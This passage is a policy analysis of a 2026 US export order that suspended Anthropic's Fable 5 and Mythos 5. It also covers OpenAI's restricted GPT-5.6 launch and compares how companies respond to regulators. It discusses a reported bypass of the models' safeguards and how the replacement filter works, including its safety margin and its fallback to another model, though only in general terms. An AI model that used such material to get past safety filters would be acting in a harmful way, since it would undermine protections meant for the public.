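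Anthropic would have taken a serious risk by defying the letter. The 2018 statute behind US export controls allows prison sentences of up to 20 years for wilful violations, and the government could have tried to count each foreign user as a separate violation. The models ran on servers controlled by Anthropic or its cloud partners, so the company could not plausibly have claimed that it was unable to comply.

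Blocking users by location would not have satisfied the order, which also covered foreign nationals inside the United States, including Anthropic employees. Anthropic had no reliable way to check nationality as people logged in, so it cut off every user. Clearview had a similar problem identifying British and Canadian faces, but it kept them all.

### The government's reasons

The administration did not publish its evidence. Sacks said the bypass, or "jailbreak", let people use a cyber weapon. An official told Axios that the administration did not regard other companies' models as national security threats because none surpassed the level Mythos had set.

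Anthropic disputed this on the night of the shutdown. Its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) described the bypass as narrow and the flaws it had revealed as minor and already known. The company later tested other models on the same material, and *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) reported that several weaker models found the same flaws. In one case, Fable 5 had also shown how an attacker could exploit a flaw, and all eight other models Anthropic tested could do that too. They included Haiku 4.5, one of Anthropic's own weaker models, and Kimi K2.7, an open-source Chinese model that a US order to Anthropic could not withdraw.

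Anthropic ran these tests on its own product, but outside experts mostly agreed with the results. Katie Moussouris, who runs the security firm Luta Security, read Amazon's report and told Axios that the government's response seemed "way out of line" with it. Alex Stamos, formerly Facebook's head of security, led an open letter asking the government to lift the order. According to SC Media, the letter called models of this class "quite good" but "not uniquely good" at finding and exploiting flaws. The experts were not entirely detached, since Anthropic had given Moussouris the report and many security professionals wanted to use the models. But Anthropic also says that government researchers at the Center for AI Standards and Innovation tested the old and new safeguards and agreed that both were extraordinarily strong, a claim that would have been very risky to invent.

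The dispute's outcome also suggests that the weakness was limited. According to press accounts cited by Herrera and Nolan, officials initially wanted safeguards that nobody could bypass, which many experts say no developer can build. They eventually accepted a filter aimed mainly at one technique. If anyone who got past Fable 5's safeguards could have used it as a weapon, that filter would have done little to fix the problem, because people will almost certainly find other ways past the safeguards.

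Officials may have been reacting to more than Amazon's report. Herrera and Nolan describe a disagreement over who could use Mythos. The government had approved a list of 111 organisations, but Anthropic later told officials it had added about 50 more, including a South Korean telecommunications company that the administration suspected of ties to China. A source close to Anthropic said it quickly cut off a telecommunications company when the government asked. By then, the expansion had damaged trust, and the National Security Agency was pushing for emergency export controls before Fable 5 came out. A source familiar with the government's thinking complained to Axios of a "lack of seriousness" and said the order would never have come if Anthropic had moved to fix the problem or pause access.

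Anthropic had also helped make the government's case by telling the public for two months that Mythos was too dangerous for general release. The security researcher Peter Girnus wrote in a post, "Eventually a government takes you at your word" (quoted in Kahn, 2026, *Anthropic disables Fable and Mythos AI models*). Girnus had a point, but Anthropic's warnings were about Mythos without its safeguards, while the dispute was about how well Fable 5's safeguards worked.

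Some observers suspected retaliation. Anthropic had been fighting the Pentagon over a contract since the winter, Sacks had called the company "woke", the order applied to no other developer, and Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth publicly celebrated it. Two weeks later, though, the administration also asked OpenAI to delay GPT-5.6, even though OpenAI's chief executive had sat beside the president at that month's G7 summit. This makes pure retaliation less likely, but hostility may still explain why Anthropic received an order with almost no warning while OpenAI received a request. Officials could have had a real security concern and acted on it faster because the model was Anthropic's.

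### Whether using a model counts as exporting it

The Commerce Department can privately tell a company, in an "is informed" letter, that a particular kind of export now needs a licence. These letters take effect immediately, without public consultation, and the department had used them to restrict Nvidia's chip sales to China. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* says the letters usually concern specific trading partners and calls the breadth of this one unprecedented.

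Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* identifies two provisions that the letter cited. The first covers military-intelligence users from a defined set of countries, including Russia, China and Venezuela, so it is a poor basis for a rule that also barred British and Japanese citizens. The letter also did not specify which military-intelligence uses the models would serve. The second provision allows interim controls on emerging technology essential to national security. It fits a new frontier model better, but the government still had to show that Anthropic was exporting something.

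Export law covers technology sent abroad and also "deemed exports", which are releases of technology or source code to a foreign person inside the United States. If Anthropic gave a foreign employee there the model's weights, the billions of numbers that make up the model, that would probably qualify. An ordinary user never receives the weights, because Anthropic's computers run the model and send back only its answers.

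The department's rules make it hard to call this exchange a release of the model. In 2016 it said that "potential access" to technology does not count as a release, and it has treated cloud computing as a service outside the regulations. Harvard Law Review suggests the government might respond by pointing to distillation, in which a rival trains its own model on the replies. Anthropic has accused DeepSeek and other foreign developers of this. But the deemed-export rule exempts programs in the form a computer runs, even though engineers can sometimes reconstruct the source code from them. If that possibility does not make sharing such a program a controlled release, it is unclear why the possibility of distillation should make a chatbot's replies one.

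The legal scholar Alan Rozenshtein took a more generous view of the government's position in *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (2026), arguing that the legal framework was at least plausible. Some of the model's answers, such as information needed to develop equipment or software for cyberattacks, might themselves be controlled technology, and giving one to a foreign user would then be an export. But this theory most easily justifies controls on dangerous answers. To ban every answer, including help with a cover letter, the government would have to show that Anthropic's filters could not block the dangerous ones, which was the point in dispute. Rozenshtein also pointed out that the House of Representatives passed a bill in January extending export law to foreign remote use of controlled technology, evidently because its members thought existing law did not clearly cover it.

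Anthropic could also have invoked an exemption for software that is already widely available to the public, a defence the Harvard Law Review calls plausible. But this is hard to reconcile with the argument about release, because if users never receive the model, Anthropic has not made the model itself public. The company would have done better to rely on the meaning of "release". The order also raises a free-speech question, because US courts have treated published computer code as protected speech. Charlie Bullock, a researcher at the legal think tank LawAI, told Herrera and Nolan that the letter was on "very shaky legal ground".

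The legal scholar Peter Swire told Scientific American that the government's real goal was to stop everyone, including Americans, from using the models. If so, export law was an indirect way to do it, but federal law has no general procedure for recalling an unsafe AI model. The ban on foreign users worked as a recall only because Anthropic could not distinguish them from Americans. A developer that checked its customers' citizenship could have kept serving Americans under the same order.

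A complete shutdown is easier to enforce on a cloud-hosted model than on software that people can copy. comma.ai's driving software stayed in circulation because anyone could copy it, but nobody outside Anthropic and its cloud partners could keep Fable 5 running. Tech Policy Press published an argument that access to a cloud-hosted model may be even harder to regulate than copied software. That may be true of a rule that admits only some users, since people can borrow accounts or hide where they are.

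Anthropic thus had a better argument about definitions than Uber had in 2016, when Uber denied that its cars were autonomous, but Anthropic did not keep operating while it made the argument. A court case could have taken months, and losing could have meant criminal charges. The company had also just filed confidentially to list its shares, at a valuation of $965 billion. Bove (2026), in *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff*, noted that open hostility with the administration could have hindered the listing. A customer, Legion Legaltech, sued the government on 23 June. The controls ended a week later, and no court is known to have decided whether using a hosted model is an export.

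### What Anthropic gave to end the controls

Anthropic's senior technical staff were in Washington within two days of the order and met Commerce officials on 15 June. By the next day the talks were at an impasse. Tom Brown, an Anthropic co-founder, later met Lutnick, while Amodei kept a low profile to reduce friction, people familiar with the talks told Wingrove and Metz.

The government let Mythos 5 return first, when Lutnick cleared it on 26 June for a list of more than 100 US companies and federal agencies. Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026) quotes the letter, which also let those organisations' foreign employees, and Anthropic's own, use the model. This removed the need to check nationality for a small group of known customers, but Fable 5 stayed offline. Releasing the more powerful version first made some sense because the government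 could choose who received it.

Four days later the government lifted the controls on both models. Fable 5 returned on 1 July, 19 days after the shutdown. By then Anthropic had made several commitments, which it set out in its announcement.

| Commitment | What it involves | Who can check it |
|---|---|---|
| A new filter | Blocks the reported technique in over 99% of cases, but also stops more harmless requests | Government testers, and users who notice the refusals |
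| Early government access | Officials test the most capable new models and their safeguards before broad release, with help from Anthropic's staff | The government |
| Information sharing | Anthropic tells officials about significant bypasses and misuse, and gives them its threat reports before publication | Mostly Anthropic itself |
| Joint research | Anthropic provides staff and computing power for government testing and research | The government |

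The filter is a separate, smaller AI system that examines requests and answers and blocks those that look like hacking. Anthropic deliberately sets it to block many requests that are probably harmless as a safety margin, so somebody who finds a minor way around it will usually reach only material within that margin. The new version blocks more, so it is more likely to mistakenly cut off Fable 5's help with routine coding or debugging.

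The new filter's benefit is less certain. When it blocks a request, Opus 4.8 answers instead, and Anthropic found in its own tests that Opus 4.8 could do what had alarmed the government. If the company's account of the weakness is right, the filter cannot have made an attacker's work much harder. Anthropic accepted a worse product for many customers partly to settle a dispute over a risk it considered small.

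The other commitments were less of a change. Anthropic had worked with the government on pre-release testing for nearly two years, and it described its list as a mix of existing work and new proposals. It did promise more access than before, including to the safeguards as well as the models. According to a letter reported by DW, Lutnick lifted the restrictions after Anthropic agreed to look for security risks proactively, cooperate on protocols for future models and report malicious activity. The department could reimpose restrictions, according to the letter. After the restrictions ended, Anthropic said it was still coordinating with the government on which other Glasswing partners could have Mythos 5.

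Anthropic also began working with Amazon, Microsoft and Google on a common scale for judging bypasses. Its proposal would score each bypass on how much ability it adds beyond existing tools, how many kinds of attack it helps with, how easily someone could turn it into an attack and how easily others could find it. A shared scale would have been useful on 12 June, when the two sides had no agreed way to say how serious the problem was. But the developers have an interest in the result. By Anthropic's description, the bypass that led to the order would score low on at least the first two measures, so officials may want to help write the scale.

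Throughout the dispute, Anthropic accepted that governments should be able to stop a dangerous release. In an essay earlier that month, Amodei had proposed giving them this power, based on outside assessments and with protection against political favouritism. Anthropic's statement on the shutdown asked for a process set out in law that is "transparent, fair, clear, and grounded in technical facts". Its complaint was consistent with its earlier call for strong rules, because the order had no published standard. The company also had a commercial reason to prefer a law, which would apply to its competitors too.

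### OpenAI's limited release of GPT-5.6

In late June the White House's cybersecurity office and its science and technology office asked OpenAI to release GPT-5.6 only to a small group of government-approved partners. Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* reported that this was the first time the US government had asked an American developer to restrict a model before launch. A source told Axios that GPT-5.6 had "Mythos-like" capability and that the administration wanted to be sure the model's safeguards were adequate.

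OpenAI agreed to the request, and on 26 June announced a preview of GPT-5.6 for approved partners. Sam Altman told employees in a memo that this was "not our preferred long term model" and that the company would work towards a more sustainable approach. He hoped to release it generally a couple of weeks later, and OpenAI launched it publicly in July.

The request had no legal force, but the earlier order against Anthropic made it more credible. OpenAI had just seen Anthropic refuse a demand on the afternoon of 12 June and receive an export order within hours. OpenAI may have cooperated anyway, since the Axios source said the company had begun working with the administration on the release before Anthropic's shutdown and had let the White House preview the model.

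OpenAI's customers also lost less than Anthropic's. People were already using Fable 5 for their work when it became unavailable, while most of OpenAI's customers had to wait for a model they had never used. This makes a delay before launch easier for a developer to accept and for a government to request. The harm is also harder to see because no existing service has stopped.

### The unpublished review framework

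President Trump had signed an executive order on AI security on 2 June, a week before Fable 5 came out. In it, he asked developers to show the government powerful new models before releasing them and told agencies to set up a voluntary testing process by August. Axios reported that disagreements among administration officials over how strict and how mandatory the process should be had delayed the order for weeks. The process did not yet exist when Amazon's warning arrived, and officials used export law instead.

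The administration finalised the framework by 3 August and invited companies to the White House the next day. CBS News' *Trump administration finalizes AI framework, official says* reported that an official confirmed this but gave no details of the contents. The framework was still unpublished in mid-October, when Conner (2026) called the arrangement a "de facto" licensing system in *The Many Open Questions*. It was still unclear which models the framework covered, who had access to it and whether it prevented developers from sharing models with foreign governments. The last question matters to OpenAI and Anthropic because the EU's AI Office can now demand access to their models.

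There is considerable evidence for the charge that the government is in effect licensing models. An official told Axios in June that any model at Mythos's level or above would have to go through the administration, and Lutnick's letters left him free to restrict Anthropic again. A developer that skips a voluntary review therefore risks a compulsory order, and would have to stop selling its model while it disputed the order's legality. A person familiar with the matter told Axios that companies "will not screw with the White House".

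Compared with ordinary licensing, the federal review mostly disadvantages the developer. Uber could read California's permit conditions in advance and expect a decision within days, but a frontier developer has no published standard for the review and no known deadline or right of appeal. This gives the government more freedom to respond to an unexpected danger, but also lets it favour one company over another without outsiders noticing. Rozenshtein argues that if Washington wants to switch frontier models on and off, Congress should set meaningful standards and a defined process.

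Defenders of the voluntary approach can argue that a statute would take years, while models change within months. The cooperation in June suggests that informal arrangements can work quickly, since the government got a change to one model and a staged launch of another in under three weeks. The security objections to a private review before launch are also weaker than those to the shutdown, which took away a tool that people were using to defend their systems.

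Both companies have released more capable models since August, and no second order like the one of 12 June has become public. This is equally consistent with a review that works smoothly, a review that requires very little, and companies privately changing or delaying models to avoid trouble. Because the framework is secret, outsiders cannot tell whether officials have asked for any of the launch dates or safeguards they see.

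### The Pentagon's designation of Anthropic

In Anthropic's dispute with the Pentagon, the company was the one refusing. The Pentagon wanted a contract allowing it to use Claude for "any lawful purpose", while Anthropic wanted to exclude autonomous weapons and mass surveillance of Americans. In February 2026 President Trump ordered federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's models, and in early March the Pentagon declared the company a supply-chain risk, which barred defence contractors from using Claude on Pentagon contracts, Kahn reported. No American company had received that label before. Anthropic sued. In August a federal court in California held that a parallel designation under a different law was unconstitutional retaliation for the company's speech. In September a federal appeals court upheld the Pentagon's designation by two votes to one, and that ruling still stood in mid-November,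 according to the law firm Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026). Anthropic has asked the full appeals court to rehear the case. By refusing the Pentagon's terms, Anthropic lost government business but broke no law, since a company may turn down a contract. Keeping Fable 5 online after 12 June, however, could have led to criminal charges.

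## What explains the different responses

Anthropic switched off two models within hours of a US order, while Clearview AI has gone more than four years without carrying out European deletion orders. The table compares these and the other main cases, two of which are general laws rather than refusals directed at a particular company. Whether an authority achieved what it wanted at the time is partly a matter of judgment.

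| Case | Authority | Form of refusal | First response | Final response | Time to resolution | Aim met? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Uber's test cars, 2016 | California DMV | Order to stop, then revoked registrations | Carried on and disputed the definition | Moved to Arizona | 1 week | Yes, in California |
| comma.ai's kit, 2016 | NHTSA | Demand for information | Cancelled the kit | Released the software free | 1 month | Partly |
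| Cruise, 2023 | California DMV | Suspended permits | Stopped nationwide | Cooperated, then lost its funding | 14 months | Yes |
| Tesla's advertising, 2023 | California DMV | Threat to suspend licences | Contested it at a hearing | Changed the names and sued | 27 months | Mostly |
| Clearview AI, from 2022 | European data protection authorities | Fines and deletion orders | Denied jurisdiction | Ignored the EU orders, appealed in the UK | Open after more than 4 years | No |
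| PimEyes, from 2021 | Two German authorities | Questions, then proceedings for a fine | Disputed that it identifies people | Carried on from abroad | Open after 5 years | No |
| Nvidia's A100 and H100, 2022 | US Commerce Department | Licence requirement | Designed chips below the limits | Sold them until the limits changed | 14 months | No |
| Nvidia's H20, 2025 | US Commerce Department | Licence requirement | Lobbied | Won permission to resume sales | 3 to 4 months | The government changed its aim |
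| xAI's turbines, from 2024 | Shelby County and Mississippi | None: both accepted an exemption | Ran turbines without permits | Obtained permits for some, fights a lawsuit | Open after 2 years | Not the permit law's aim |
| ChatGPT in Italy, 2023 | Garante | Order to halt | Blocked Italy and negotiated | Changed notices and user controls | 4 weeks | Partly |
| Replika in Italy, 2023 | Garante | Order to halt | Withdrew | Returned with weak age checks | Over 4 months to agree terms | Partly |
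| DeepSeek in Italy, 2025 | Garante | Order to halt | Denied jurisdiction | Left its website open | Open after 22 months | No |
| DeepSeek in South Korea, 2025 | Data protection commission | Advice to suspend the app | Suspended downloads | Changed its practices | 10 weeks | Mostly |
| Meta's training on posts, 2024 | Irish data protection authority | Request | Paused | Resumed with better notices | 347 days | Partly |
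| Siri AI, 2026 | European Commission | Rejected Apple's terms | Withheld the feature | None yet | Open after 6 months | Partly |
| Escaped AI agents, 2026 | EU AI Office | Requests for information | Sent documents voluntarily | Answered formal requests | Open after 4 months | Too early to say |
| SB 53, 2025 | California | General law | OpenAI sought exemptions, Anthropic gave support | Published frameworks | In force for 11 months | Partly |
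| AB 2013, 2024 | California | General law | xAI sued | Appeal pending | Open after 11 months | Undecided |
| Fable 5 and Mythos 5, 2026 | US Commerce Department | Export licence order | Switched both off | Negotiated new commitments | 18 days | Disputed |
| GPT-5.6, 2026 | White House offices | Request | Limited the release | Launched publicly | A few weeks | Apparently |

### What the authority controls

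Companies stopped fastest when the authority controlled something they needed. California controlled the registrations and permits that Uber and Cruise needed, and both were off its streets within days. The Commerce Department could prosecute Nvidia and Anthropic, whose staff and property are largely in the United States. European regulators had no comparable power over Clearview, and Italy had none over DeepSeek.

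Regulators' control over a developer's assets explains some cases poorly. DeepSeek suspended its app in South Korea, where it had no obvious assets to lose. comma.ai gave up its kit before NHTSA had penalised it. Control also achieves little if officials do not use it, as with xAI's turbines and PimEyes' European funds.

The type of sanction also matters. A halt takes effect while the company is still contesting it, but a fine usually isn't collected until the dispute ends. The Irish Times' *Why it may take years for Google to pay* (2026) reported that Ireland's Data Protection Commission had imposed about €4.5 billion in fines and received barely €20 million, or 0.4%. A court must confirm each fine before the company has to pay. Distance explains a similar gap for Clearview, but Google, Meta and TikTok all have large offices in Dublin. Most of the money will probably be paid eventually,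 but a company can keep earning from the disputed conduct in the meantime.

### Friendlier places

Uber's move to Arizona is the clearest case of a company leaving for lighter rules. PimEyes moved abroad, though before it faced any formal proceedings. xAI built its second power plant across the state line in Mississippi, but officials in Memphis had been no stricter. Most large developers stayed where they were. OpenAI and Anthropic remained in California after SB 53, and Altman dropped his threat to leave the EU within two days of making it.

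Companies still warn that they or their competitors will move elsewhere. According to *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (2025), OpenAI has argued that "regulatory arbitrage" will drive AI development to places with little oversight. Research on other industries supports a weaker version of that claim.

Bohn, Neumark and colleagues (2025) found in *Are Company Headquarters Leaving California?* that California lost a net 1,250 headquarters between 2011 and 2021, or 2.3% of more than 53,000. Annual departures rose from about 240 to over 400, and the companies tended to choose states with lower taxes and less regulation. But they kept their other Californian branches and did not shrink them relative to those of companies that stayed. The Hoover Institution, a think tank at Stanford, compiled its own list from media and government reports and found that the rate of departures had more than doubled.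 It believes that most moves go unreported. Both groups found that departures have risen, and they differ mainly over how much this matters. Bohn and colleagues' data cannot separate the effects of regulation and taxes, and they end before California passed its AI laws.

Studies of manufacturers also find small effects. The OECD's *Foreign direct investment and energy prices* covers 3,364 listed companies in 24 countries from 1995 to 2008 and uses energy prices as a proxy for environmental rules. When energy at home became 1% more expensive relative to energy in China, companies' foreign assets rose by about 0.5%. The researchers estimated that a carbon tax of $55 a tonne would raise the foreign share of a company's assets by 2.6 percentage points, from an average of 27%. They studied only companies that already had assets abroad. *The impact of energy prices on industrial investment location*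 (Saussay and Sato, 2024) found that a 10% increase in the energy price gap between two countries increased cross-border acquisitions by 3.2%. Saussay and Sato also expected one country's carbon price to have only a modest effect.

A company can also shift work between sites it already has. In *Real effects of climate policy*, Bartram, Hou and Kim (2022) studied American industrial plants before and after California introduced tradable limits on greenhouse gas emissions in 2013. Companies that were short of money cut emissions at their Californian plants by 33% relative to their plants in other states. They then raised emissions by 29% at the plants in other states, where they had spare capacity. Companies with easier access to finance did not make this shift.

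Uber fits half of this pattern. It already had a mapping project in Arizona, but it was not short of money. A frontier developer could similarly move a training run to a data centre in another state, but it would still have to obey SB 53 to sell its models in California.

### Room in the wording

Nvidia, Tesla and xAI each changed a product or described it in a way that seemed to put it outside the rules. Nvidia lowered its chips' link speed, Tesla called its software driver assistance, and xAI called its turbines temporary. Their success depended on officials as much as on the wording of the rules. California's DMV, for example, rejected Uber's argument about human monitoring but accepted much the same argument from Tesla.

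General rules leave developers more room to redesign their products than orders aimed at specific products do. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) describes the government's actions on Anthropic's models as "targeted, company-specific". Anthropic could not avoid an order that named Fable and Mythos by redesigning them, and Nvidia had the same problem with the H20.

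But the wording of a rule does not explain which companies obey it. Anthropic had a good argument that serving a model's answers is not an export, and it complied anyway. Clearview had a serious argument about the meaning of "monitoring" but never made it in an EU court. Loose wording seems to matter most to companies that want to keep operating lawfully, because they can then comply without giving up much.

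Under the newest AI laws, developers write much of the wording of their own commitments. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* compared twelve companies' frameworks with risk management practices from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Scores ranged from 8% for Cohere to 34% for Anthropic, with a median of 18%. The researchers concluded that the commitments were often too vague to tell whether a company had kept them. They scored the written frameworks rather than the companies' conduct, and they acknowledged that low scores may be natural in such a young field.

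### Dependence on the market

A company's dependence on a market explains only some of these responses. Clearview had no European customers and ignored European regulators. Cruise needed California's permits to run its business, and it cooperated. But OpenAI changed its product for Italy within a month, although it earned little revenue there, probably to protect its access to the rest of Europe. DeepSeek, whose chatbot was free, rejected the Italian regulator but worked with the South Korean one, a difference that revenue cannot explain. Meta and Apple depend heavily on Europe, yet both withheld products there.

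A company may apply one market's rules everywhere if that market is valuable enough. The legal scholar Anu Bradford calls this the Brussels effect. According to Frankenreiter's *Cost-Based California Effects*, Bradford's conditions for it are a large market, a capable regulator, strict standards, customers who cannot easily move out of the law's reach, and a product that is hard to divide into regional versions. *The Brussels Effect and Artificial Intelligence* (2022) applied similar conditions to the first draft of the AI Act and treats the spread of rules as a matter of degree.

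Studies of privacy law, the best-tested example, disagree about how strong the effect is. Frankenreiter collected the privacy policies of 693 websites every week from November 2017 to October 2019, a period that includes the start of the GDPR. Only a small minority of US services extended GDPR-compliant terms to everyone, and most of those that changed their policies to meet the law limited some of the new protections to Europeans. But a study by Kevin Davis and Florencia Marotta-Wurgler, described in NYU Law's *Catching Spills*, found that 75% of 177 firms used exactly the same wording for EU and US residents. Both results could be right if firms use a single text that reserves certain rights for Europeans. The two studies also used different samples.

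A company's privacy policy may not match its conduct, so other researchers measured what companies do. Yu, Yin and Zimmeck (2026), in *Global Web, Local Privacy?*, visited 525 globally popular websites from servers in ten countries and counted connections to trackers. The sites connected to 50.5% fewer trackers on average when visited from EU countries, while 28% showed cookie banners in all ten countries. The researchers call this a moderate Brussels effect, but conclude that EU law works mainly as a "Brussels shield" for people in Europe. But *Measuring the Brussels effect through access requests* found that companies also became better at answering Canadians who asked to see their own data after the GDPR took effect, which the researchers attribute mainly to the EU's willingness to enforce its rules strongly.

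The AI cases are just as mixed. OpenAI gave users everywhere a setting to keep chats out of training, and Waymo left freeways across the United States after a Californian order. But Meta wrote a separate licence restriction for Europe, and Apple left Siri AI out of European iPhones only. Companies seem to extend a change when a second version would cost more than the change. Davis and Marotta-Wurgler found that a physical presence in the EU was the strongest predictor of spillover to American users. They suggest that European staff may persuade their American colleagues to take the GDPR seriously. That could not happen at a company with no European office, such as Clearview.

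### The calculation for Clearview and a large developer

The deterrence inequality, G < p × (F + L), combines control and market dependence in one calculation. The example below treats Clearview as if it had chosen once, at the start, between deleting European faces and risking all the EU fines. The hypothetical developer is deciding whether to skip a duty under the AI Act.

| Quantity | Clearview | Large developer |
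|---|---|---|
| G (gain from defiance) | $22.5 million, if deletion costs a tenth of the company's $225 million value | $100 million saved on testing and documentation |
| p (chance of a sanction) | 5% | 30% |
| F (fine) | $110 million, the EU fines at an exchange rate of $1.15 to the euro | $150 million, a tenth of the maximum for a company with $50 billion in turnover |
| L (other losses) | Zero, because it has no European customers | $250 million, from losing 5% of $10 billion in EU sales at a 50% profit margin |
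| p × (F + L) | $5.5 million | $120 million |
| Prediction | Defy | Comply |

Clearview's fines, valuation and lack of European customers come from the record, as does the AI Act's maximum fine of 3% of turnover. The other numbers are assumptions, and p again covers both kinds of loss.

Clearview would obey only if regulators had more than about a 20% chance of collecting the fines. If a deletion order would end Clearview's business, as the company argued in the hearing that Burt covered, obeying would cost it the full $225 million, and it would not obey even if regulators were certain to collect.

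The developer complies mainly because of its customers. If the fine were the only consequence, the developer would expect to lose $45 million by skipping the duty, and it would skip it. A long appeal weakens the fine further, because $150 million paid in five years is worth about $93 million today at 10% interest. The expected loss from the fine and customers together would then be $103 million, which is only just enough to make the developer comply.

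The result also depends on whether anyone notices the breach. At the original values, the developer complies if p is above 25%. Customers and regulators can see that a company is selling a banned product, but they may never learn that it skipped an internal test. If this difficulty of detection lowers p to 10%, the expected loss falls to $40 million, and skipping the test becomes profitable.

### Legitimacy and unenforced promises

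Companies often obey orders they consider wrong. OpenAI blocked ChatGPT in Italy even though Altman believed it complied with privacy law, and Anthropic kept Fable 5 offline while disputing the case against it. Anthropic accepts that governments should be able to stop unsafe releases, which may have made obeying easier, but it also faced criminal penalties.

An explanation based on how long companies expect an interruption to last fits some cases better. OpenAI hoped the delay to GPT-5.6 would last only a couple of weeks, and Meta paused a training plan it meant to resume. But Luka left Italy without knowing when or on what terms it could return. Companies also rarely publish how long they expect an order to last, and what they say about its legitimacy may be a justification for a decision they have already made.

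Promises that nobody enforces are a better test of whether companies act out of conviction. Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, scored 16 companies on pledges that most of them had made in 2023. They turned the pledges into 30 yes-or-no indicators and looked for evidence in what the companies had published by the end of 2024. The average score was 53%, with OpenAI highest at 83% and Apple lowest at 13%.

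All 16 companies published their models' capabilities, which also helps sell the models. Eleven scored zero on protecting model weights from theft, and the average was 17%. (The results section gives 22.9%, which is impossible if 11 companies scored zero and none scored above 66.7%.) A zero means only that the researchers found no public evidence, and a company has good reasons not to describe its security in detail. Some high scores are equally uninformative, because companies that make no images or audio automatically passed the indicators on watermarking them. Two researchers scored every item separately and initially agreed on 76% of them.

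The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) used a panel of seven experts to grade nine companies on 37 indicators. Anthropic did best with a C+, while xAI, DeepSeek and Mistral failed. Mistral came last although it had signed the EU's code of practice, and Meta, which had refused to sign, came fourth. Signing the code was therefore a poor guide to the rest of a company's safety work, at least as this panel judged it. The grades are biased toward companies that answered the institute's survey, since answering counted as an indicator and the five that answered took the top five places. One panel member also leads Encode, a sponsor of SB 53.

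A legal duty does not guarantee compliance either. AIAL's *Enforcement day is here! 39 public summaries assessed, 20 still missing* examined the training-data summaries that the AI Act requires, as the Commission gained its power to impose fines, and found that 20 were still missing. Some of these may be for older models, whose deadline has not yet passed. The researchers found Google's, Anthropic's and Mistral's summaries only by chance, on separate pages.

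Together, these studies suggest that companies do some of what they promise without being forced, especially when it is cheap or good for business. Conviction may explain why Anthropic supported SB 53 when its competitors did not, but it explains much less about which companies stopped when an authority said no.

### What the cases cannot show

The table's 20 entries are too few, and too many of them are related, for any statistical method to reliably separate the effects of the five explanations. The Garante and California's DMV account for three entries each, and several companies appear more than once, so one regulator's habits or one company's lawyers could produce what looks like a general pattern. If each explanation is either present or absent, there are 32 possible combinations, more than the number of entries.

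The explanations also tend to occur together. An authority usually has the most control over companies in their home market, where they also have their investors, many of their customers and a reputation to protect. Anthropic faced all of these pressures in June 2026, so nobody can tell which was decisive. DeepSeek's two responses are the most useful comparison because the company and product were the same, but the two regulators made different demands.

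Companies that quietly obeyed are mostly missing from the table, and they may have obeyed for different reasons than the companies in it. If most companies comply after a private phone call because they respect the regulator, the public cases would understate how much the regulator's legitimacy matters.

Cars, chips and face search are also imperfect comparisons for frontier models. Outsiders can watch a car or test a chip, but they may not know how a developer uses a model internally. Clearview and comma.ai were far smaller than OpenAI or Google and had much less to lose in other markets. The closest cases are ChatGPT in Italy, the 2026 order against Anthropic and the request to delay GPT-5.6. All three concerned access to a product that officials already knew about, so they provide little evidence of how a developer would respond to a rule about work it does in private.
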